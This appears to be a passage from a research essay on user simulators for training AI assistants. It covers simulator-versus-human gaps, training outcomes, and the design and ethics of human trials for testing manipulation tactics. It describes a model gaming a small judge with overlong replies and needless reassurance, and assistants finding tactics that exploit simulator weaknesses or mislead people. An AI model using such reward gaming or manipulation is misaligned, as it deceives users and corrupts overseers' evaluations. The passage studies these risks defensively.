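*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played customers in the same 165 service tasks. On an index of how closely simulators matched people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and too generous in their ratings, and better general models weren't reliably better at imitating users. When the assistant made a mistake, the simulators tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. The small-error trick wouldn't work on such a user, because it depends on someone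 pointing out the first error.

These differences affect what training achieves. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained assistants in conversations with different simulators and tested them on 283 people (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026). Training with a language model instructed to act like a user raised the assistant's reward, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time. When the simulator had been trained on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. Other language models supplied the reward in both cases, so the study tested the simulators as conversation partners but not as raters.

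A simulator built from human text may have weaknesses that no person shares. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model got higher scores from a small judge model by writing overlong replies and adding needless reassurance, but this worked less well on a stronger judge. Researchers can train a model with one simulator and test it with another to catch some of the tactics that exploit these weaknesses. Suh and colleagues' assistants often did much worse with a simulator they hadn't trained with. But simulators that learned from similar text may share weaknesses that people don't have.

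A simulator may also lack weaknesses that people have but nobody has described, and testing with more simulators can't reveal a weakness that all of them lack. Records of behavior could help, because people's reactions can show a weakness they have never put into words. Dezfouli and colleagues' simulated player learned from people's choices. But records show only how people reacted to past events, so they are little help in predicting reactions to a tactic nobody has tried. The records would also need to include unusually vulnerable people.

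### Trials with people

Trials could show whether a tactic found with simulators works on people. Each volunteer could talk to an assistant that uses the tactic, one that gives the same facts without it, or a neutral one. Researchers would measure how much the volunteers approved of the assistant, what they believed, and how they spent a small sum of money. They could also ask whether volunteers noticed the tactic, test whether a warning protects them, and check a month later whether any false belief remains. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 50% to 55%, they would need about 1,600 people in each group.

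Training with people is harder because it takes so much of their time. A run of fifty rounds, each with 160 ten-minute conversations, would take more than 1,300 hours. The 24 approval runs in the budget experiment would take 32,000 hours.

Training a model on volunteers is harder to justify than testing a fixed one, because nobody can properly describe to them the risks of a tactic the model hasn't yet discovered. It would be safer to search for tactics with simulators, have people review the results, and test only fixed versions of the model on volunteers. The topics should be invented or trivial, such as the price of an imaginary painting, and not a volunteer's health, debts or relationships. Volunteers should be able to stop at any time, and the researchers should correct any false beliefs before they leave.

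These limits reduce what the trials can show. People who have agreed that an assistant may mislead them will probably be more suspicious than usual, and a tactic that fails on someone making a choice about an imaginary painting might work on someone deciding whether to leave a marriage. Researchers also shouldn't test manipulation on people in crisis, who may be the easiest to harm. With permission, they could study such people's past conversations instead.
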